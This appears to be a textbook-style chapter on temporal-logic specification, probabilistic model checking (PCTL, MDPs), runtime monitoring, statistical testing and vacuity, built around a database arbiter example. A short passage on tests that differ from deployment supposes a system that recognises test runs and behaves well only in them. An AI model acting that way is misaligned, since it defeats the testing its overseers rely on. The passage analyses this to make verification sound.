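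Assumptions are also necessary when a grant can last longer than one step. If every grant lasts m steps and the arbiter can't interrupt it, the last of n simultaneous clients has to wait for n − 1 others, so k must be at least (n − 1)·m. If clients may hold the database for as long as they like, no k is realizable. No k is realizable either if the network can lose any number of grants, so the requirement then has to set a probability of meeting the deadline instead.

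For some realizable specifications, the arbiter can't freely mix choices from different strategies. Bloem and colleagues discuss a single client whose requests must be granted in the same step or the next, with no two grants in a row. The arbiter can grant each request at once or one step later. If requests arrive at steps 0 and 2, either strategy works when used for both, but granting the first request late and the second at once puts grants at steps 1 and 2, which breaks the rule against consecutive grants.

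### What large bounds cost

A long deadline written with F≤k takes hardly more space than a short one. The formula F≤21600 g2 is a few characters long, but expanding it with X gives 21,601 alternatives. Many synthesis tools need the expanded form, so shortening the time step from a second to a millisecond makes their input about a thousand times longer.

Cimatti and colleagues introduced extended bounded response LTL, a language specifically for such formulas. Bounded operators can be nested freely. Outside them, the language allows X, G and "release", an operator closely related to W, but not the unbounded F and U. Every formula expresses a safety property, and the language can express both mutual exclusion and bounded response. *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (2021) proves that, with past operators added, the language can express every safety property that LTL with past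 operators can. Without past operators, it can express fewer safety properties.

Their synthesis method first rewrites the bounded parts so that they refer to the past. With Y for "at the previous step" and O≤2 for "at this step or one of the two before it", bounded response for k = 2 becomes

X X G(Y Y r2 → O≤2 g2)

From step 2 on, if agent 2 made a request two steps ago, it must have received a grant in that step or since. An automaton can check this using only the input it has already read. The last stage is a game in which the controller must keep this automaton out of its error states forever.

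The rewriting expands the numerical bounds, and the running time depends on them. The method of Cimatti and colleagues takes time exponential in the length of the formula if the formula has no numerical bounds, and doubly exponential time (the exponent itself grows exponentially) if it does.

Heim and Dimitrova use one game state with a timer that counts down, instead of expanding the formula step by step. Expanding F≤50 g gives "g now, or F≤49 g at the next step", and so on down to F≤0 g, with a separate game state for each of the 51 formulas. Solving the games with timers still takes exponential time in the worst case, so their method also approximates. It treats timer values near the start and the end exactly and groups those in between into one block, which it refines only if the result is unclear. In one of their examples, which has a timer of 1,000 steps, approximation reduces the calculation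 from 1,000 rounds to 7.

Heim and Dimitrova tested their program on 24 specifications for an office robot that cleans and serves coffee, with bounds of up to 21,600 steps (the number of seconds in six hours). It solved 22 of them within the 15-minute limit. Strix, a leading synthesis tool for full LTL, solved 9, and the tool by Cimatti and colleagues solved none. On the largest coffee task without extra conditions, the new program needed about 10 seconds and Strix ran out of time. Heim and Dimitrova wrote these robot tasks themselves, with large bounds in mind. On older benchmarks that weren't designed around large bounds, their program was only about as fast as the existing tools. The results support using timers for long deadlines, but they don't show that long deadlines are generally quick to handle. The slowest robot task the program solved had two rooms and took more than ten minutes.

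### Promptness

Sometimes a designer wants to rule out ever-longer waits but has no specific bound in mind. Orna Kupferman, Nir Piterman and Moshe Vardi proposed Prompt-LTL for this in 2009. It has a "prompt" version of F, which requires that some bound exist without specifying it. The arbiter answers agent 2 promptly if a single k makes G(r2 → F≤k g2) true of all its runs.

An arbiter that makes agent 2 wait one step for its first grant, two for its second, three for its third and so on satisfies G(r2 → F g2), but it isn't prompt because the waits eventually exceed any bound k. Such an arbiter needs a counter that can grow without limit. If an arbiter has only N states and all its runs satisfy G(r2 → F g2), agent 2 never waits more than N steps. During a longer wait, the arbiter would visit some state twice, and it could then repeat that loop forever without giving agent 2 a grant.

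This argument fails if the response depends on a fairness assumption. Strong fairness excludes the run in which agent 1 gets the database forever, but it allows runs in which agent 1 gets it any finite number of times in a row before agent 2 has a turn. Under its assumptions, the simplified arbiter therefore guarantees that it will eventually answer agent 2, but not within any fixed bound k.

Promptness also cannot be refuted by observation, because a large enough k would accommodate any waits in a log. Even a proof of promptness may not help a user much, since the argument from repeated states only limits the wait to N steps, and an arbiter with 30 bits of memory can have about a billion states.

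## How are requirements written when the system may sometimes fail?

Suppose the arbiter's grants travel over a network that loses one message in five. The arbiter resends agent 2's grant at every step until it arrives, so agent 2, while waiting, gets it at each later step with probability 0.8. The arbiter cannot guarantee any deadline, but only about one request in ten million waits longer than ten steps.

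In 1994 Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a logic for requirements that combine a deadline with a probability. Their example is the requirement that a service follow a request within two seconds with a probability of at least 98%. If the arbiter's steps last one second each, it fails this requirement, because a grant arrives within two steps with probability 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.96. Within three steps the probability is 0.992.

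### Markov chains

A PCTL formula is true or false in a state of a model, and the simplest model is a Markov chain. It consists of a set of states, an initial state, a label for each state that lists its true propositions, and a table of probabilities for the next state. Here is a chain for agent 2 alone, which makes a request with probability 0.1 whenever it is idle:

| Current state | Next: idle | Next: waiting | Next: granted |
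|---|---|---|---|
| idle, label {} | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| waiting, label {r2} | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| granted, label {g2} | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 1. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the path idle, waiting, waiting, granted has probability 0.1 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.016. That is also the total probability of all infinite runs that begin this way.

*Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, lists two assumptions behind these products: the next state depends only on the current one, and the probabilities never change over time. For the arbiter, they mean that a message is no more likely to be lost just after the network has lost another.

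### The P operator

PCTL has state formulas φ, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas ψ, which are true or false of a run:

φ ::= true | a | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | P~p[ψ]

ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ U≤k φ

Here a is an atomic proposition, p is a number from 0 to 1, k is a whole number, and ~ stands for <, ≤, ≥ or >. The formula P~p[ψ] is true in a state s if the probability that a run from s satisfies ψ meets the bound ~p. The temporal operators mean the same as in LTL, and U≤k means "until" with a deadline of k steps.

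The other operators are abbreviations. F≤k φ means true U≤k φ, as before. Every run satisfies either G φ or F ¬φ, so P≥p[G φ] abbreviates P≤1−p[F ¬φ].

With a deadline of three steps, Hansson and Jonsson's kind of requirement becomes

P≥1[G(r2 → P≥0.98[F≤3 g2])]

The inner P applies to a state in which agent 2 is requesting. The outer part, P≥1[G …], applies the requirement to every state the chain can reach. A formula can nest P in this way because P~p[ψ] is itself a state formula. Nesting also lets PCTL say that it always remains possible for the robot to reach a certain room, written P≥1[G P>0[F room]], which LTL cannot express.

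"With probability 1" is slightly weaker than "on every run". Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate this with the example of tossing a coin until it lands tails. An endless series of heads is possible, so not every run reaches tails. But that series has probability zero, so P≥1[F tails] is true. The arbiter's chain satisfies P≥1[G(r2 → P≥1[F g2])] for the same reason. No fairness assumption is needed, because an endless series of lost messages already has probability zero.

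### Computing a bounded until

To check P≥p[φ₁ U≤k φ₂], a program computes the probability for every state at once:

1. It gives the value 1 to every state where φ₂ is true, and these values stay fixed.
2. It gives the value 0 to all other states. Where φ₁ is also false, the value stays at 0, because the run has already failed.
3. For each remaining state, it replaces the value with the average of the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. It does this k times, always using the values from the previous round.

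After j rounds, each value is the probability of success within j steps. For F≤k g2, φ₁ is simply "true", so no state fails early:

| Rounds | idle | waiting | granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.168 | 0.992 | 1 |

The entry 0.992, for example, is 0.2 · 0.96 + 0.8 · 1. After three rounds, P≥0.98[F≤3 g2] is true in "waiting" and "granted" and false in "idle". Agent 2 isn't requesting in "idle", so the implication r2 → P≥0.98[F≤3 g2] is true in all three states and the whole formula holds. With a deadline of two steps, the formula would fail, since 0.96 is below the 0.98 threshold.

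The program evaluates nested formulas from the inside out. *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Katoen, 2018) gives an example with a probability threshold of 0.92, in which a system must reach a goal within 137 steps without passing through an illegal state, then stay there for the next 31 steps with probability 1. The program first finds the states from which the system stays at the goal, then treats that set like an atomic proposition.

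When an until formula has no deadline, the program can't finish the calculation in a fixed number of rounds. It first finds the states where the probability is exactly 0 or 1, which depends only on which transitions are possible, and then solves a system of linear equations for the rest. In an example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a sender succeeds with probability 0.98, fails with probability 0.01, and otherwise waits a step and tries again. The probability x that it succeeds without failing satisfies x = 0.98 + 0.01x, so x = 98/99.

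In the same example, making the inequality strict can change whether a requirement holds. The sender needs one step to start up, so from its initial state it succeeds within two steps with probability exactly 0.98. That state therefore satisfies P≥0.98[F≤2 succ] but not P>0.98[F≤2 succ].

Checking a PCTL formula takes time proportional to its length and to its largest deadline, and polynomial in the size of the Markov chain. Katoen remarks that deadlines are small in practice. A six-hour deadline in one-second steps would take 21,600 rounds of computation, though each round is quick.

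The threshold can be hard to choose in advance. *The P operator*, from the manual of PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, therefore also describes queries of the form P=?[ψ], which return the probability instead of true or false. A designer can compute P=?[F≤k g2] for several values of k and see that each extra step cuts the share of late grants by a factor of five.

### One promise per request or one per run

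"Requests get a grant within three steps with 98% probability" has two readings:

- Per request: P≥1[G(r2 → P≥0.98[F≤3 g2])]
- Per run: P≥0.98[G(r2 → F≤3 g2)]

The per-request formula requires each grant to have at least a 98% chance of being on time, while the per-run formula requires at least a 98% chance that every grant in the run is on time. The arbiter grants each request on time with probability 0.992, so it meets the per-request requirement. But the probability that it grants three independent requests on time is 0.992³, or about 0.976, which is too low for the per-run requirement. For 1,000 requests, the probability falls to 0.992^1000, or about 0.0003, and on average eight grants are late. With infinitely many requests, the probability that all grants are on time is zero.

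For all 1,000 requests to succeed with probability 0.98, the arbiter can miss the deadline for only about one request in 50,000. That requires extending the deadline from three steps to seven, or raising the network's delivery rate from 80% to about 97.3%.

A system can satisfy the per-run promise and still violate the per-request formula, so the per-run promise isn't always the stricter of the two. For example, an arbiter might start up in a broken mode with probability 0.01 and never grant anything, but otherwise grant every request immediately. It satisfies the per-run promise with probability 0.99, but it violates the per-request formula because a request in the broken mode has no chance of a grant.

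A similar problem can arise during a single wait. Suppose the first attempt to deliver a grant succeeds with probability 0.99 and each later attempt with probability 0.5. A new request gets its grant within three steps with probability 0.9975. But after one failed attempt r2 is still true, and the probability of a grant within the next three steps is only 0.875, so the per-request formula is false. If the promise is meant only for new requests, the specification needs a separate proposition that is true only at the first step of each request.

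PCTL's grammar does not allow the per-run formula. After P, it allows one temporal operator applied to state formulas, but in G(r2 → F≤3 g2) the F≤3 is inside the G without its own P. Baier, de Alfaro and colleagues (2018), in *Model Checking Probabilistic Systems*, give a similar requirement that PCTL cannot express: whenever someone presses button 1, the system stays operational until someone presses button 2.

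Probabilistic LTL allows any LTL formula after the probability operator P. A larger logic, PCTL*, contains both probabilistic LTL and PCTL. Baier and colleagues think requirements in ordinary language may be easier to translate into LTL, while PCTL has faster algorithms that are also easier to program.

A safety property like this one can be checked with the monitors from earlier sections. The countdown monitor for G(r2 → F≤3 g2) runs beside the Markov chain, and the probability that the property holds is 1 minus the probability that the monitor ever reaches "violated". Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues apply this method in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* to a system that should give a warning before it shuts down, but shuts down without one with probability 0.2. The combined model therefore reaches the error state with probability 0.2, and the property holds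 with probability 0.8. Once the monitor is part of the model, the per-run promise can also be written as the PCTL formula P≥0.98[G ¬v], where v marks the violated states.

LTL formulas that are not safety properties need automata that read infinite runs. Forejt and colleagues note that the size of such an automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though in practice the automaton is usually much smaller than the model of the system.

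Some requirements fall between the two promises by allowing a limited number of failures. PRISM's *Property specification* includes the example P<0.1[F≤100 num_errors > 5], which requires the chance of more than five errors in the first 100 time units to be below 10%. The arbiter's model could likewise count late grants. The probability of more than 15 late grants in 1,000 requests is below 1%, so the arbiter would meet the requirement "at most 15 late grants per 1,000 requests" with at least 99% probability.

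### Time horizons for "never"

The same arithmetic applies to invariants. Suppose a fault causes a double grant with probability ε = 0.000001 at every step. The probability of no double grant in n steps is (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. With one-second steps, it falls to one half after about eight days. P≥p[G ¬(g1 ∧ g2)] is therefore false for every p above zero, however small ε is, so we cannot use the unbounded formula to tell a reliable arbiter from an unreliable one.

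Adding a time horizon restores the difference. P≥0.999[G≤n ¬(g1 ∧ g2)] requires that, with probability at least 0.999, no double grant occurs in the next n steps. The arbiter satisfies this requirement for n = 1,000, or about 17 minutes. Over a day of 86,400 steps, the probability of no double grant is only about 0.917. The designer would have to reduce ε to about one in 86 million to raise that probability to 0.999.

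A probability of failure means little without a time horizon. Baier and colleagues give the example of a guarantee that the probability of a failure within the next 100 steps is at most 10⁻⁸. If a system only just meets this guarantee and the risk is the same at every step, the risk per step is about 10⁻¹⁰. A failure is then more likely than not over ten billion steps, which a fast program can take in a day.

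The safe reinforcement learning library MASA also supports bounded invariants. Its *Temporal Operators* documentation defines a bounded "always" operator with a probability threshold. The library computes it by using the bounded "until" operator to find how likely a violation is within the horizon.

A horizon that starts at step 0 covers only the beginning of the run. A rolling promise needs a nested formula, with d for a double grant:

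P≥1[G(¬d → P≥0.999[G≤1000 ¬d])]

This formula requires that, from every reachable state without a double grant, the probability of having no double grant in the next 1,000 steps is at least 0.999. Without the condition ¬d, the formula would be false if a double grant were possible at all, because a state that already has one cannot satisfy the inner part.

An unbounded "never" requirement can still hold with positive probability if the danger ends. In a finite Markov chain, this probability is positive exactly when the system can reach, without a violation, a set of violation-free states that it never leaves. For example, if the agents shut down permanently after 1,000 steps, the probability that a double grant never occurs is about 0.999.

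### Best-case and worst-case probabilities

A Markov chain needs a probability for everything that can happen. But the arbiter's designer may not know how often agent 1 makes requests, or may not yet have decided which agent to serve first. A Markov decision process (MDP) can leave these unspecified. Each state has one or more possible actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. Forejt and colleagues list several things that the choice between actions can model: an unknown environment, components that run in parallel in an unpredictable order, parts of the system that are unknown or too complex to model in detail, and the choices of a controller.

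A policy is a rule that picks an action at every step. It may choose at random, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. Once we fix a policy, only chance remains, so the model behaves like a Markov chain. PRISM's manual defines P~p[ψ] for an MDP to mean that the probability of ψ meets the bound ~p under every policy. A program checks P≥p by computing the minimum probability over all policies, and P≤p by computing the maximum. For a bounded until, the algorithm changes only in step 3, where it takes the smallest or largest of the weighted averages that the available actions give. Katoen's later lectures, which cite Andrea Bianco and Luca de Alfaro (1995) for the syntax, describe the same logic over both Markov chains and MDPs.

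Suppose both agents are waiting, and at each step the arbiter can try to send a grant to either one, with the usual 0.8 chance of delivery. If agent 1 makes a new request after every grant, a policy can keep choosing agent 1 and never try agent 2. The minimum probability of F≤3 g2 is then 0, and the maximum is 0.992. A rule that the arbiter may try agent 1 at most once while agent 2 waits raises the minimum to 0.96, because at least two of the three attempts go to agent 2. Under this rule, the shortest deadline that meets the 98% requirement is four steps.

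Which of the two numbers matters depends on what makes the choice. A guarantee has to cover the worst policy if the choice belongs to the environment or an unfinished part of the design, but one good policy is enough if it belongs to a controller that the designer can still program. The formula ¬P<p[ψ] means that some policy satisfies ψ with probability at least p, since it negates the claim that every policy stays below p. PRISM can also output a policy that achieves the best value.

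The best policy may depend on the time left. In a small model by Forejt and colleagues, a system can attempt a task by a safe or a risky procedure. The safe one succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the system to the start. The risky one succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in failure. With time for one attempt, the risky procedure is best, with a success probability of 0.5. With time for two, the best policy is to try the safe procedure first and, if that doesn't succeed, the risky one, which gives a success probability of 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.65. With no deadline, repeating the safe procedure succeeds with probability 1.

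Each P in a formula considers the policies afresh, which Forejt and colleagues warn can make nested formulas subtle. The same thing happens when P operators stand side by side. With both agents waiting, this formula is true:

¬P<0.98[F≤3 g1] ∧ ¬P<0.98[F≤3 g2]

A policy that makes all three attempts for agent 1 gets it a grant with probability 0.992, and a different policy does the same for agent 2. But no single policy can give each agent a grant with probability at least 0.98. That would require both agents to get a grant with probability at least 0.96, and both get one only if at least two of the three attempts succeed, which has probability 0.896. Checking whether one policy meets several targets requires a different method, multi-objective model checking.

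### Failures that come together

The figure of 0.992 is 1 − 0.2³, which is correct only if the losses are independent. Networks often fail for several seconds at a time. Suppose the network still loses 20% of messages overall, but after a lost message the next is lost with probability 0.6. An average request then misses a three-step deadline with probability 0.2 · 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.072, nine times as often as before. Bringing that probability below 2% requires a deadline of six steps.

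A Markov chain can represent network outages if its states record whether the network is working. The per-request formula then becomes harder to satisfy, because it must hold in every reachable state, not just for the average request. A request that arrives during an outage is still waiting after k steps with probability 0.6^k, so the 98% promise needs a deadline of eight steps. The designer has to decide whether the promise should hold even during an outage or only on average.

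Clustering can make the per-run promise easier to meet. If late grants still affect 0.8% of requests but come in groups of ten, a run of 1,000 requests contains 0.8 groups on average. If the groups occur independently, the chance of no late grants in the run is about 45%, compared with 0.03% when individual late grants occur independently.

Independence also matters for backup components. One of Forejt and colleagues' formulas requires the probability that two sensors fail at the same time to be below 0.05. Two sensors that each fail on 1% of days fail on the same day with probability 0.0001 if they are independent. If they always fail together because they share a power supply, the probability is 0.01, a hundred times higher. A model that includes only a separate failure probability for each sensor will produce the lower number, and the model checker cannot detect the mistake.

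### Estimated probabilities

The delivery rate of 0.8 also has to come from somewhere, usually from a log. With a delivery rate q, the probability of a grant within three steps is 1 − (1 − q)³, which is at least 0.98 only if q is about 0.729 or higher. If the log contains 100 independent messages, of which 80 arrived, a 95% confidence interval for q runs from roughly 0.71 to 0.87. The log is therefore compatible with a network that breaks the promise, although the calculation with q = 0.8 gives 0.992. With 800 deliveries out of 1,000, the interval is about 0.77 to 0.82 and the promise holds throughout. (Estimating the probability of the whole requirement directly from sampled runs is an alternative to building a model.)

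Parametric model checking leaves q as a symbol and returns a formula such as 1 − (1 − q)³, so the designer can see which values of q are good enough. The designer can also give the model an interval for q and let an imaginary opponent choose the value, which is how an MDP handles other unknowns. For q between 0.7 and 0.9, the probability of a grant within three steps lies between 0.973 and 0.999, so a 98% requirement is neither proved nor refuted. Extending the deadline to four steps raises the lower end to about 0.992, which meets the requirement for every q in the interval.

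## How is a system tested against such a formula?

Given a Markov chain, a program can compute exactly how often the arbiter's grants will be late. If a model lists only which states can follow which, without probabilities, a program can still decide whether every run satisfies an LTL formula, which is called model checking. Without a reliable model, testers have to work from runs of the real system, which support weaker conclusions.

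### Searching a model for a counterexample

A model usually has infinitely many runs, so a model checker doesn't examine them one by one. It looks for a single run that violates the formula φ:

1. It negates φ and builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy ¬φ.
2. It combines this automaton with the model, so that each combined state pairs a state of the model with a state of the automaton.
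3. It searches the combined states for an accepted run. Any such run is a counterexample. If there is none, every run of the model satisfies φ.

The automaton has to read infinite traces, so it is usually a Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if it can visit accepting states infinitely often while reading the trace. Because there are finitely many combined states, an accepted run exists exactly when the search can reach a cycle that contains an accepting state. Standard graph algorithms can find such cycles (Bollig, 2026, *Runtime Verification*).

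Here is a small model in which each agent asks for access whenever it doesn't hold a grant:

| Arbiter state | Label | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| free | {r1, r2} | held by 1, held by 2 |
| held by 1 | {g1, r2} | free |
| held by 2 | {r1, g2} | free |

Let φ be G(r2 → F g2). Its negation is F(r2 ∧ G ¬g2), meaning that at some step agent 2 makes a request and gets no grant then or later. A two-state automaton accepts the traces that satisfy this negation. It starts in the state "watching", and its only accepting state is "starved".

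| Automaton state | Step with g2 | Step with r2 but not g2 | Step with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| watching | watching | watching or starved | watching |
| starved | no next state | starved | starved |

When agent 2 makes a request, the automaton may stay in "watching" or move to "starved" on the assumption that the request will never be granted. If a grant does come, that assumption was wrong and the attempt ends.

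The search starts with the arbiter in "free". The automaton reads {r1, r2} and can move to "starved". If the arbiter then gives agent 1 the grant, the automaton reads {g1, r2} and stays in "starved". Next the arbiter returns to "free", and the automaton is still in "starved". The search has already seen this combination, so it has found a cycle with an accepting state. The counterexample is

{r1, r2}, {g1, r2}, {r1, r2}, {g1, r2}, …

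which is the same unfair run that strong fairness excluded earlier. To check the formula under that assumption, we can give the model checker the implication "if strong fairness holds, then G(r2 → F g2)", and the cycle no longer counts as a violation.

We can also repair the arbiter by making the agents take turns. The model then needs two "free" states, one for each agent's turn, and passes through its four states in a fixed order. From any combination with "starved", the arbiter reaches "held by 2" within three steps, and the automaton has no next state there. There is therefore no accepting cycle, so this finite search proves the formula for every infinite run of the new model. It also shows that agent 2 never waits more than three steps.

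For a bounded response or any other safety property, a counterexample can be a finite path that ends in the violation.

The amount of computation needed depends mainly on the size of the system. Ball and Kupferman note in *Vacuity in Testing* that the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, but the system is typically much larger than the formula and is the bottleneck. Twenty components with ten states each can have 10^20 combined states.

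A successful check covers only runs of the model. The proof for the turn-taking arbiter assumes that both agents always ask again, so it doesn't cover an agent that stops asking halfway through a wait. A counterexample also needs checking against the real system because, as Bollig points out, a model that leaves out details may allow runs that are impossible in reality. If agent 1 actually pauses after every write, the run above might never happen, and the designer would have to add the pause to the model and check again.

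### The verdicts a monitor can reach

A monitor needs only the trace, so it also works on a system without a model. However, the model checker's argument about cycles doesn't apply to a trace alone. Suppose the log of a real arbiter contains {r1, r2}, {g1, r2}, {r1, r2}. The first and third states look the same, but the arbiter's memory may have changed in between, for example to record that agent 2 is next. As Bauer and colleagues explain, a repeated observation therefore doesn't show that the system can repeat the loop forever.

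Which of the three verdicts a monitor can ever reach depends on the formula:

| Formula | Satisfied | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant, G ¬(g1 ∧ g2) | never | after a double grant | until then |
| Response, G(r2 → F g2) | never | never | always |
| Bounded response, G(r2 → F≤k g2) | never | after a missed deadline | until then |
| Eventuality, F g2 | after a grant | never | until then |
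| ¬g2 U r2 | after a request with no earlier grant | after a grant with no request | until then |

Even when an arbiter works perfectly, its monitor never reaches a definite verdict on the invariant or the bounded response. The monitor can return "satisfied" for these properties only if the specification covers a limited period. For example, G≤1000(r2 → F≤3 g2) covers only requests made up to step 1,000, so its monitor reaches a definite verdict by step 1,003.

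Bollig calls a formula monitorable if every finite trace has some continuation that leads to a definite verdict. The response formula is not monitorable, but all safety properties are, and so are all properties that a finite trace can always confirm when they hold, such as F g2. Bauer and colleagues show that the class also includes properties of neither kind, contrary to a popular belief that monitoring suits only safety properties.

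The problem isn't rare. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 usable LTL formulas from a published collection of specifications, and reported that 43 of the monitors had a single state, "inconclusive" (their article later gives 44). The other monitors had about as many states as their formulas had symbols, far below the worst case.

The verdicts in the table are for a black-box system, which could do anything next. A monitor built from a model of the system can sometimes decide earlier. In one of Bollig's examples, each run of the model contains either one error or one "safe" signal, but never both. Once the signal appears, the monitor can report that no error will ever occur. A monitor built from the turn-taking model could report the response formula as satisfied immediately, although this verdict would depend on the model being right.

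A monitor may also miss a violation because it cannot observe some propositions. Bollig compares several small systems with a hidden error. If a visible signal always follows the error two steps later, an observer can always detect the error. If the signal comes eventually but with no limit on the delay, the observer will detect the error, but there is no bound on when. If the system looks the same with and without the error, no monitor can detect it. A log that records writes but not grants creates this problem for the arbiter, because a double grant leaves no visible sign if only one of the agents writes.

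### Estimating a violation rate from sampled runs

One monitored run is weak evidence of how the next will go. Statistical model checking estimates how often a system violates a formula by sampling many independent runs, counting the violations and inferring the rate from that count. Each run needs a definite verdict, so the formula has to cover a limited period.

Suppose no violation occurs in n runs. If each run has probability p of a violation, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. For any p of 1% or more, it is at most 0.99^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, we need this number to be at most 5%:

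0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

We therefore need 299 runs. The 95% means that a system with a rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time, not that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%.

For small rates, the required number of clean runs is about 3 divided by the rate. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs, and claiming one below 0.01% takes 29,956. These numbers don't depend on the system's size, which is the method's main advantage over an exhaustive search.

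The test usually fails systems that are only slightly better than the threshold. A system with a true violation rate of 0.8% meets the requirement, but it has only about a 9% chance of producing 299 clean runs. If we allow one violation, the test needs 473 runs. We have to choose the number of runs and allowed violations before looking at the results. A tester who keeps running new batches of 299 until one is clean will eventually pass a system with a violation rate of 1%, and has about a 51% chance of doing so within 14 batches.

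Like any failure probability, the result also depends on the time horizon. If each test run lasts 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one violation over 100 periods of that length could still be as high as 63%.

Sampling can't replace a worst-case calculation either. In a Markov decision process, each sampled run needs a policy to choose the actions. The results apply only to the policies tested, and an untested policy could do much worse.

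### Tests that differ from deployment

The calculation assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the runs we want to draw conclusions about. Suppose the arbiter never violates its specification under light traffic but does so in 30% of runs under heavy traffic. If heavy traffic occurs in 2% of test runs and 20% of deployment runs, the violation rate is 0.6% in testing and 6% in deployment. More tests with the same mix would only measure the 0.6% more precisely.

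Tests give no information about situations they leave out entirely. If 5% of runs in deployment are of a kind that never occurred in the tests, all of those runs could fail. A 1% bound on the failure rate of the other runs then gives an overall bound of 5% + 0.95 · 1%, or 5.95%.

A system that recognises tests creates a bias that the tester can't correct by copying the mix of traffic. Suppose it recognises a fraction q of the test runs and always behaves well in those, but violates the specification at rate v in runs that it takes for real ones. The rate in tests is then (1 − q)·v, and 299 clean runs only support the claim

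v < 1% / (1 − q)

The bound on v is 10% if the system recognises 90% of tests, but rises to an uninformative 100% if it recognises 99%. The tester can't determine q from the runs, so they need separate evidence about it. Sampling and checking runs from deployment avoids the difference between testing and deployment, but then any violation happens in real use.

### By how much a run meets a requirement

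A grant that arrives just before the deadline and one that arrives at once both count as successes. For numerical requirements, testers can measure the margin instead. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, applies temporal operators with time intervals to quantities that change over time. Sogokon and colleagues use it to specify that a vehicle always keeps a minimum distance from an obstacle and reaches its target within T time units.

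The degree of satisfaction, often called robustness, gives each formula φ a number ρ(φ, t) at each time t:

- For x ≥ c, it is x(t) − c. For x ≤ c, it is c − x(t).
- For G[a,b] φ, "always", it is the smallest value of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b.
- For F[a,b] φ, "eventually", it is the largest value of ρ(φ, t′) over the same interval.

"And" takes the smaller of two degrees, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. The formula is true if its degree is positive, false if negative, and borderline if zero.

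Suppose we measure the database's write delay d once a second, in milliseconds. One requirement, G[0,5](d ≤ 100), is that the delay stays at or below 100 ms for five seconds. Another, F[0,5](d ≤ 20), is that the delay is 20 ms or less at some point within those five seconds.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay d | 40 | 70 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 100 − d | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 90 |
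| 20 − d | −20 | −50 | −70 | −40 | −10 | 10 |

The smallest value in the third row is 10, so the run meets the "always" requirement by 10 ms. The largest value in the last row is also 10, so it meets the "eventually" requirement by 10 ms. If the time limit were four seconds, the second result would be −10 ms and the run would fail that requirement. Measurement errors of less than 10 ms couldn't change any of these verdicts.

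Testers can use the degree to search for failures by repeatedly changing the inputs in whichever direction lowers it. But it describes only one moment of the run. Under a 100 ms limit, a delay that reaches 90 ms once and a delay that stays there for five seconds both have a margin of 10 ms. The degree also isn't a probability. If one part of a formula is in milliseconds and another in metres, taking the smaller number makes sense only after someone has chosen a common scale. True-or-false propositions like g1 and g2 have no margin to measure.

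Conditional requirements can produce misleading scores. Suppose that whenever the delay reaches 80 ms during seconds 0 to 2, it must fall to 20 ms within three seconds. The run in the table meets this requirement by 10 ms. An idle database with a constant delay of 5 ms meets it by 75 ms, because its delay stays that far below 80 ms. The idle run gets the higher score although it doesn't test recovery.

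### Passing without being tested

The same thing happens with ordinary LTL. Every run without a request satisfies G(r2 → F≤3 g2), even if the arbiter is switched off, which is called a vacuous pass. Ball and Kupferman cite a report by Beer and colleagues that, in hardware verification, typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first checks of a new design. In that group's experience, such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

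The general definition is that a formula passes vacuously if some part of it has no effect on the result. To test a part that occurs once, the checker replaces it with whatever makes the formula hardest to satisfy. That is "false" if the part stands under an even number of negations and "true" if the number is odd. Written without the arrow, the arbiter's formula is G(¬r2 ∨ F≤3 g2), which gives two checks:

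- Replacing g2 with "false" gives G ¬r2. If this also passes, agent 2 never made a request.
- Replacing r2 with "true" gives G F≤3 g2. If this also passes, agent 2 gets regular grants regardless of its requests.

Passing the second check isn't necessarily a fault. An arbiter that alternates steps between the agents satisfies G F≤3 g2 and answers every request on time. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues) cites studies in which the people doing the verification didn't regard every detected vacuity as a problem. It adds that some definitions of vacuity need algorithms that require a lot of computation, so users may wait a long time for results that don't interest them.

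For tests, Ball and Kupferman distinguish between strong vacuity, in which the system makes part of the formula irrelevant, and weak vacuity, in which the chosen tests do. If G ¬r2 is true of every possible run, somebody should examine the system and the specification. If it is true only of the test runs, adding tests with requests may be enough. The simple replacement check takes little computation for tests, since it only evaluates the changed formulas on existing runs.

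*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a similar check for individual traces. The check creates a second formula, which states that the trigger never occurs, and flags any trace that satisfies it. If the original formula covers only requests made in the first five seconds, a trace whose first request comes at second 6 still passes vacuously.

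A test that includes requests may still leave the deadline untested, because the countdown monitor never leaves "idle" if every request is granted in the same step. Ball and Kupferman therefore also check which of a monitor's transitions the tests use, by removing one transition at a time and asking whether the tests would still pass. If the monitor has only one possible move at each step, marking the transitions it takes during the tests is enough. If the countdown transitions are all unmarked afterward, no request had to wait.

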